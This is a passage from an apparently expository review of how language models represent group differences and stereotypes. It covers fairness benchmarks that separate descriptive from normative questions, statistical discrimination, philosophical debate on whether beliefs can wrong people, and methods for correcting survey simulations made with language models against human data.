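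The researchers classed a link as harmful if its median harm rating was at least 4. A second question recorded whether raters believed the link was frequent in reality, but the researchers did not compare the links with any data on the groups. Of the 50 links rated most harmful, the raters judged 26 to be frequent in reality and 18 not to be, with no clear verdict on the other six. The link between Jewish people and finance, which 16 models produced in at least one direction, was among those they judged not to be frequent. They did judge the link between low income and little education to be frequent. All 23 models produced that link, and official statistics support it in many countries.

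A count of harmful links helps in judging how a model's stories might affect readers, but it does not measure inaccuracy. The question about frequency is also ambiguous. Most raters said the link between unemployment and homelessness is frequent, which is right if it means that homelessness is more common among unemployed people than among others, but wrong if it means that most unemployed people are homeless. The raters' answers are stereotypes, in the neutral sense, and researchers could check them against a census.

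Harm ratings also depend on who gives them. About 90 percent of the raters were white, and each link had only about eight ratings. When the 23 models rated the same links, their average ratings correlated with people's at .62. The models rated links involving age, religion or income as less harmful than people did, and links involving gender as more harmful.

### When the right answer depends on the group

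Treating all groups alike can cause errors. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's image generator after it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis. Wang and colleagues argue that most fairness tests would not catch this kind of mistake. They found that a model ignoring group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 language model benchmarks they reviewed.

One paper sorts 37 benchmarks into three types. *Descriptive* benchmarks ask about the world as it is, so only they have a criterion for whether an answer is right or wrong. *Normative* benchmarks ask what should happen, so their answers depend on values. *Correlation* benchmarks don't specify which of these they are asking. For example, one might ask a model to complete "The woman worked as" without saying whether the answers should match real employment. More than half of the 37 were correlation benchmarks.

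Wang and colleagues wrote four descriptive and four normative benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. The descriptive ones cover religion by country, the make-up of occupations, American discrimination law and asylum claims. In one legal question, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must choose whether the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the baseball cap, because US employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The normative ones cover topics such as which groups deserve more help to enter an occupation and who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

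The researchers use two scores. Suppose a model's answers are as follows.

| | Correct group | Other group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ (1,000 questions) | 600 | 100 | 300 |

| | One group | Other group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups do not differ (1,000 questions) | 100 | 100 | 800 |

*DiffAware* is the share of real differences that the model correctly identifies, here 600/1,000, or 0.60. *CtxtAware* is 600/(600 + 100 + 100), or 0.75, and it falls when the model reports differences that don't exist. Random guessing gives one third on both. Each score can mislead by itself. A model that correctly identified ten real differences and answered "no difference" to everything else would have a perfect CtxtAware score but a DiffAware score of 0.01. CtxtAware also ignores the 100 cases where the model picked the wrong group, which do lower DiffAware.

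In late 2024, the researchers tested ten models, all since superseded, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two established fairness benchmarks, but seldom reached 0.75 on either of the new scores, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, but capability was unrelated to DiffAware scores.

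Telling models to be unbiased mostly made them less accurate about real differences. The researchers tried four such prompts on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The drop was largest on the normative questions. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so the models also reported more differences where there were none.

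The descriptive results are more relevant here, because a low score on the normative questions may mean only that a model reflects different values. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight benchmarks for that reason. But even the descriptive questions test only whether a model can identify which group has more of something. A model that identified women as over-represented in nursing but exaggerated the gap threefold could still get full marks, so these scores can't replace the exaggeration ratio.

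### Facts about groups and guesses about individuals

*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (Huang, Yan et al., 2025) also separates facts from fairness, but tests fairness by asking about individuals. Its checklist, *FACT-OR-FAIR*, uses 19 American statistics, such as poverty, voter turnout and life expectancy. The *objective queries* ask which sex or which of four racial groups has the highest or lowest figure. The *subjective queries* describe a situation, such as a supermarket guard deciding which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting. Each person is randomly assigned a name, age, sex and race, and over many runs the model should choose each group equally often.

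The factuality score is the share of correct answers. The fairness score combines two parts, *E* and *K*, as *E* + *K* − *EK*. *E* is the entropy of the model's answers divided by its maximum, so it is 1 when the model names every group equally often. *K* is 1 when the model gives the same mix of answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of a question, and it approaches 0 as the two mixes diverge. A model that always answered "men" would have an *E* of 0 but a *K* of 1, so it would count as perfectly fair.

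Huang and colleagues prove that factuality limits *E*. If a model gives the right one of *k* answers with probability *a*, the other answers share the remaining 1 − *a*. Entropy is highest when they share it equally, which gives

maximum *E* = [−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

With four options, the maximum is 1 when the model is right 25 percent of the time, 0.90 at 50 percent, 0.31 at 90 percent and 0 at 100 percent. The maximum also holds for averages over many questions with the same number of options, because the curve bends downwards.

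The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, that both scores come from the same set of answers, and that fairness means naming every group equally often. The last assumption is reasonable for the supermarket guard but not for a factual question. A model that always correctly named the group with the highest life expectancy would have an *E* of 0, but its answer would not be unfair. Huang and colleagues don't expect high fairness scores on factual questions either. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't always answer a question correctly and also vary its answer, but not that a model that knows the facts about groups must treat individuals unfairly.

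Their results also support this point. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, answered 84 to 97 percent of the factual questions about sex correctly, and all had combined fairness scores of 97 or 98 out of 100 on the subjective queries. On race, they answered only 40 to 55 percent of the factual questions correctly, where random guessing would get 25 percent.

A model's *E* can also be far below the theoretical limit. On the factual questions about race, GPT-4o was right 55 percent of the time. That accuracy would allow an *E* of up to 0.86, but its *E* was 0.04. It mostly repeated the same answers, right or wrong, as one would expect at a temperature of zero. Such a model could become more accurate without losing variety.

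The high fairness scores on the subjective queries show that race and sex had little overall effect on the models' choices, but the models did not necessarily answer at random. The people in each scenario also differed in age, and a model that always chose the youngest would spread its answers evenly across races and sexes.

That changed when the prompt stated which groups had the highest and lowest rates. When asked about the highest rate, the models then chose someone from the highest-rate racial group 44 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Huang and colleagues treat this as a cognitive error, reasoning that a higher rate in a group does not make every member more likely to have the attribute. But if nothing else is known about the four people, someone from the group with the highest rate is the best guess. Economists call making such guesses about people statistical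 discrimination, and whether it is acceptable is a separate question.

### Accurate and inaccurate statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish *taste-based discrimination*, which comes from dislike of a group, from *statistical discrimination*, which comes from beliefs about it. Suppose an employer knows that workers in group M average 38 points on a task and those in group F average 35. One applicant from each group scores 40 on an imperfect test. If the employer gives the group average and the test score equal weight, it estimates 39 for the applicant from M and 37.5 for the one from F. The employer's beliefs about both groups are accurate, but two people with the same score get different estimates.

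Better evidence about the applicants reduces the gap between their estimates. If the test should get three times as much weight as the group average, the estimates are 39.5 and 38.75, and the gap falls from 1.5 points to 0.75.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) points out that the employer's beliefs may also be wrong. A researcher who assumes wrong beliefs are accurate will mistake the employer's error for dislike. Of 105 economics papers on discrimination published between 1990 and 2018, only seven tested for inaccurate beliefs.

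In one experiment, 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each offered wages to 20 of these workers after seeing profiles that included nationality, sex and age but no test results. A hired worker earned the employer one cent per correct answer. The employers also estimated the average score of each group.

| Difference | Wage offers (cents) | Correct answers, actual | Correct answers, believed |
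|---|---|---|---|
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers offered Americans less than Indians, even though Americans did slightly, but not significantly, better. The employers wrongly believed that Americans did worse, and this belief was more than enough to explain the lower offers. Someone who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would instead conclude that they disliked Americans. Employers got the direction of the gap between men and women right but underestimated its size by 43 percent.

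The employers then learned the true averages and made offers to ten more workers. The Indians' advantage fell from 2.14 to 1.07 cents, but the men's advantage grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents. The increase in the men's advantage was only marginally significant in the simplest analysis, though clearer after adjustment for other characteristics. All the employers received the information, so there was no comparison group. Still, the results suggest that more accurate beliefs can make treatment more or less equal, depending on the direction of the original error.

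The same method could help explain a language model's recommendations. A researcher could ask a model what wage to offer each applicant and, separately, how well each group performs on average. If the wage gap matches the estimated performance gap, and that estimate is wrong, the recommendations look like inaccurate statistical discrimination. But the model's stated estimates may not determine its recommendations. Bohren and colleagues suggest a second test that doesn't rely on stated estimates. It varies the amount of evidence, for example by showing five customer reviews instead of one. A gap that comes from estimates of group averages should shrink as the model gets more evidence about the individual. If the gap doesn't shrink, the model may be responding to the group label itself.

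The method also needs a reliable measure of performance, which existing discrimination can distort. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to understate the speeds of white drivers than those of minority drivers. A model that reproduced the official speeding figures would look accurate while repeating the officers' bias, so it would pass the first of the five questions only because the measure was faulty.

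### Whether an accurate belief can wrong someone

Acting on a true statement about a group can be unlawful. Los Angeles once required its female employees to pay about 15 percent more into their pensions than men, because women live longer on average. In 1978 the US Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled the practice illegal sex discrimination, since many women would not live longer than the average man.

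Some philosophers argue that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it, which they call *doxastic wronging*. In a standard example told by the philosopher Tamar Gendler, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1995. A woman took him for an attendant, handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose that 95 percent of the Black men in the building worked there. Her belief about the group would have been accurate, and the same guess would have been right about most of its members.

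Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, argues that condemning racist beliefs as false or irrational is not enough, because in an unjust society the evidence may support some objectionable beliefs, and a "supposedly rational racist" could hold them without making a mistake. Basu therefore concludes that people can wrong others through their beliefs as well as their actions. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* goes further and argues that the wrong does not depend on whether a belief is true or false, or flattering or unflattering.

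*How can beliefs wrong* (2020) explains that moral considerations seem to be the wrong kind of reason for believing or doubting anything, because they have no bearing on whether a belief is true. A moral objection also seems unnecessary if the evidence already counts against the belief. The paper answers these difficulties by arguing that beliefs, like actions, are ways of relating to other people, who can reasonably expect us to take account of what they think and say.

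Basu argues instead, in *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), that the evidence needed to justify a belief can rise with the moral stakes. On this view, the same 95 percent probability might be enough to justify believing that a shop is open but not that a particular guest is a servant.

*There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* argues the opposite. It distinguishes a belief from related things that may wrong someone, such as the believer's later actions. In Franklin's case, the woman gave him an order, and she overlooked that the club's attendants wore uniforms and he did not. Either could explain why he was wronged, even if the belief itself did not wrong him. This explanation is persuasive for Franklin's case but less so when the believer says nothing and has no better evidence about the individual than the statistic.

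Jussim treats the accuracy of a belief about a group and the way people judge individuals as separate questions. Comparing one January day in Juneau with the same day in Boston would be a poor test of the claim that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts. In the research he reviews, people's judgments of an individual have an average correlation of about .70 with information about that person. The effect of stereotypes averages .10 or less, but reaches .25 when people have no such information.

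This is a good reply to critics who call a stereotype inaccurate because it doesn't fit every member of a group, but it doesn't answer Basu, who accepts that the belief may be accurate. The distinction also means that showing a belief is accurate doesn't show that it is right to apply it to a particular person.

The philosophical arguments probably do not apply to a language model itself, because its "beliefs" are only shorthand for its answers, and the argument from relationships assumes a believer who can take part in a relationship. The arguments apply more easily to the people who use the answers. Even if the letting agency replaced the model's estimates with the correct late-payment rates of 15 and 18 percent, a cut-off of 16 percent would still make every foreign-born applicant pay the larger deposit. Yet with rates that close, a tenant's birthplace would explain less than 0.2 percent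 of the variation in who pays late.

If the agency wants to use the model on applicants, the researcher should therefore do more than check the percentages. The researcher should also give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's country of birth, first without any payment history and then with three years of rent paid on time. If the recommended deposits still differ when the payment history is included, correcting the model's estimate for foreign-born tenants from 32 to 18 percent is unlikely to remove the difference.

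## Correcting the estimates and checking the correction

If a survey has measured a group, the simplest correction is to use the survey's figure. The letting agency, for example, could replace the model's 32 percent with the survey's 18 percent. Estimates for groups or questions that no survey has covered are harder to correct. Prompts that warn a model about stereotyping need no human data, but there is only weak evidence that the ones Jeoung and colleagues tried work. Most other remedies use some human answers to train the model or to adjust its estimates afterwards.

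### A straight line through three groups

Suppose a researcher has a model's estimates of support for a policy in four groups, but survey results for only A, B and C.

| Group | Model's estimate | True figure | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 41% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| D (not surveyed) | 60% | 68% | 55% |

The line that best fits the three surveyed groups is

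corrected estimate = 25 + 0.5 × model's estimate.

The correction line halves the estimated differences between groups, which the model had exaggerated, and cuts the average error for A, B and C from 7.3 points to 1.3. For D, it increases the error from 8 points to 13. The line adjusts each estimate based only on its size, so it lowers every high estimate. D's estimate was high but still below the true value, perhaps because the model had read little text by D's members.

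The 1.3-point error is also too low, because the researcher fitted the line to the same three groups. Fitting it to two groups and predicting the third gives errors of 6, 3 and 6 points, an average of 5. Small surveys also make the slope uncertain. With 50 people per group, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0 (erase all differences) to 1 (keep them as they are). With 500 per group, it runs from 0.35 to 0.65.

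### What a small human sample adds

A second kind of recalibration starts with individuals. The researcher asks a small random sample the question, has the model predict those people's answers, and also has it predict answers for a much larger set of demographic profiles. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach statistical calibration. One common version is

corrected average = human average + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for the sample),

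where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with how well the model predicts individual answers. Suppose 52 percent of the sample say yes, while the model predicts 70 percent for the sample and 68 percent for everyone. With a λ of 1, the corrected figure is 50 percent, and with a λ of 0.3 it is 51.4. The model's 18-point error cancels out. All the model contributes is a guess about how the sample differs from the population.

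*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 human answers per question. The researchers used GPT-4o mini and three small open models to estimate Americans' daily calorie intake and their average answers to two Pew questions. The average error before correction was between 35 and 86 percent of the true value, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. Correction with a well-chosen λ reduced it to between 3 and 5 percent.

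Nearly all of that accuracy came from the 100 people. The average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3. Adding the model made the 100 answers as informative as 101 to 107 answers on average, and as informative as 114 in the best single result.

The correction also did not help every group. For calorie intake, it reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but increased the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. The error fell for the other five groups the researchers checked, which were defined by race or income. A single correction can have this effect because it moves every group's estimate in the same direction. If a model's estimates are 12 points too low for men and 2 points too low for women, adding the average error of 7 points leaves them 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women.

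One solution is to correct each group separately. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends at least 50 pairs of human and model answers for each condition. But if the model gives a single estimate for a group, such as 70, subtracting its error of 18 returns the human average of 52, so the model's estimate contributes nothing. Estimates for small groups also remain imprecise. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided a Pew sample into 12 groups by race and education. The calibration set contained 355 people from the largest group but only 32 from the smallest. With 32 people, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points.

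All this assumes a random human sample. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined foreign-policy experiments and found that when the human sample over-represented certain groups, adding GPT-4o's predictions only sometimes improved the estimates.

### Rebuilding a survey from 74 people

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on the same data. The data came from 1,466 South Koreans who rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false, in May 2020. The researchers used 74 people as a pilot sample and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392 from profiles of their demographics, attitudes and news habits. They gave each person a *discernment* score, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones.

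The table compares four ways of prompting with two ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the pilot answers. The first column shows how well the simulation reproduced the correlations between discernment and 12 traits, such as age and scepticism, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second shows how far apart the simulated and real distributions of discernment were, in scale points. The third shows the correlation between each person's real and simulated scores.

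| Method | Agreement on traits | Distance | Individual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Profile, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five pilot respondents added, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five pilot respondents added, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned to write the answer | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned with a new output layer that picks the answer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

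The last method did best on all three measures, but only its advantage in distance is clear. On the other two, its confidence intervals overlap with those for asking about one claim at a time, a method that needs no pilot data. Each fine-tuning result also comes from a single run.

Recalibration made some good estimates worse. People rated the false claims 2.04 on average. The four prompting methods gave averages between 1.77 and 2.06, and recalibration moved all of them to 2.11 or 2.12, presumably close to the pilot sample's own average. This improved the worst estimate but worsened the three that had been within 0.03 of the human average. Recalibration barely changed the fine-tuned models' estimates, because a model that has memorised the pilot answers makes almost no errors on them, which leaves almost nothing to correct. The first fine-tuned model's estimate was 1.57 before recalibration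 and 1.58 after it. Researchers who want to use both fine-tuning and recalibration therefore need answers from different people for each. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for recalibration.

Choi and colleagues also checked their best model by subgroup. Its agreement on traits fell from 0.85 overall to 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives. If the pilot resembled the rest of the sample, it contained only about 11 conservatives. The interval for conservatives runs from 0 to 0.65, and even a perfect simulation would score below 1 because the correlations measured among 215 real conservatives are imprecise. The check covers only the fine-tuned model, so it can't show which groups gained least from fine-tuning.

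### Training on thousands of survey questions

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on group results instead of individual answers. They used 3,229 Pew questions and 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and Muslims. For each group and question, training moved the model's option probabilities closer to the group's real distribution. The models were base versions of Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, all since superseded.

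The researchers tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the General Social Survey. Compared with the best prompt for each model, fine-tuning reduced the average error by 32 to 40 percent on the Pew questions and 34 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey questions. (The figure in the abstract is up to 46 percent.) Fine-tuning also taught Llama 2 7B to distinguish between groups. After training, naming a group's level of education in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to that group's than naming a different level did, which was not the case before.

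To compare groups fairly, the researchers measured the share of avoidable error that disappeared, excluding error due to sampling. For Llama 2 7B, that share was 38 to 54 percent among the 22 training groups, with the smallest gains for Muslims and Hindus. Among groups absent from the training data, it averaged 43 percent but was only 30 percent for Orthodox Christians and 28 percent for people whose race was recorded as "other".

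The result for new groups is weaker than it sounds, because most of these groups were made up of people whose answers were already in the training data. For example, people aged 18 to 29 were not a training group, but their answers counted towards the results for women, liberals and Southerners. A stricter test would leave their answers out of the training data entirely.

### Personas that depart from the party line

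Adding detail to a persona may also help, but it can make the estimates worse if it only gives the model more stereotypes to apply. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* reports that people simulated with ordinary personas follow their party, while real people often hold views that don't fit together ideologically. Across three American surveys, simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones. Raising the temperature weakens these correlations, but only by making each simulated person inconsistent.

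The study instead gives each persona randomly drawn traits that stay fixed: a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and particular issues on which it departs from the party line. Personas with little interest in politics depart from the party line most often. The software then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the results to match tables of how respondents from each party answered. The researchers made these tables from half of each survey's respondents and tested the personas on the other half.

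The table shows the typical error in the correlation between two questions, calculated from the study's totals. It compares the new personas with the best alternative that answered about as consistently, at 90 percent of the human level.

| Survey | Two human samples | Qwen3.8-27B: new personas / best alternative | Gemma 4 26B: new personas / best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online political survey, 14 questions | 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
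| General Social Survey, 12 questions | 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.17 |
| Government spending, 5 questions | 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.17 / 0.19 |

The gain was smallest for Gemma on government spending. With GPT-6.1-Sol, which the study tested only on the first survey, a simple instruction to hold mixed views worked better than the other method (0.20 compared with 0.23) when both used the party tables.

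The main results are not broken down by race, age or sex, and matching the party tables does not guarantee accuracy for those groups. Suppose a third of a party's supporters are Black and two thirds are white, and that 50 percent of the Black supporters and 65 percent of the white supporters favour a policy. A simulation that put support at 80 percent among Black supporters and 50 percent among white supporters would match the party's total of 60 percent but reverse the racial difference. This version of the method also needs existing party tables for each question, so it cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has asked.

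### When a plain regression does better

A researcher may not need a language model if people have already answered the question. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open models 15 demographic details about each of 1,000 Pew respondents and eight of that person's earlier answers. The models, from the Gemma 4, OLMo 3, Qwen, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, then predicted answers to 63 questions about the economy and inequality. For each question, the researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting categories, using the same types of information and the answers of about 800 other respondents.

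The survey contained 1,281 clear differences of at least 5 points between groups. A prediction counted as reproducing one if it also showed a clear difference of at least 5 points in the same direction.

| | Median language model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Differences reproduced | 42% | 82% |
| Differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings | 76% | 92% |
| Differences in attitudes | 22% | 77% |
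| Predicted difference / real difference (median) | 0.21 | 0.74 |

Even the best language models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, reproduced only about 60 percent. Religion was among the hardest traits. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

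The regression had a large advantage because it learned from answers to the same question it was predicting. The lookup table in *When Synthetic Users Fail* had the same advantage, and larger models did no better against it. These results make regression the sensible choice for filling in skipped questions, or for estimating a small group's answers when several hundred people have answered the question, but they do not show that it is a better model of the groups. Regression is useless for a new question because it has no answers to learn from. The study did not test it with a pilot of 74.

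### How to check a correction

The researcher should first check that the corrected estimate is more accurate than one made from the same human data alone. If 100 people's answers are just as accurate without the model, the model is unnecessary. The researcher should then test the correction on groups not used to fit it, leaving out each group in turn, as with A, B and C above.

Held-out questions should cover different topics from the training data, because a model can do well on a new question that closely resembles one it was trained on. Krsteski and colleagues found that fine-tuning can transfer badly to a new topic. When they fine-tuned models on Suh and colleagues' opinion data and used them to estimate calorie intake, the error was 181 percent, compared with 88 percent for models given only demographic details in the prompt. Estimating calories is a harsh test for a method designed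 for multiple-choice opinion questions, but fine-tuning made little difference even on the two Pew questions (45 percent error compared with 48, and 33 compared with 31).

A correction that improves one measure can worsen another, so researchers also need to recalculate every measure afterward. Suppose the true figures for three groups are 45, 50 and 55 percent, and a model estimates 35, 50 and 65. Replacing all three estimates with 50 halves the average error, from 6.7 points to 3.3, but erases the correct order of the groups. A correction can also distort the spread within groups. If a researcher applied the line from the first example to each simulated person's score on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation within every group would halve.

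Real corrections have similar side effects. When Wang and colleagues added demographic details to the earlier answers in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's average error in the differences between groups fell by 1.9 points, but the model reversed the direction of 104 more of those differences.

In the same study, the researchers tested whether a simulation uses what respondents have said or only their demographic labels. They gave each simulated respondent someone else's demographic profile but kept the respondent's own earlier answers. The median model reproduced 36 percent of the real group differences when they grouped its predictions by the false profiles, and 12 percent when they grouped them by the respondents' true traits. The regression reproduced 27 percent when grouped by true traits.
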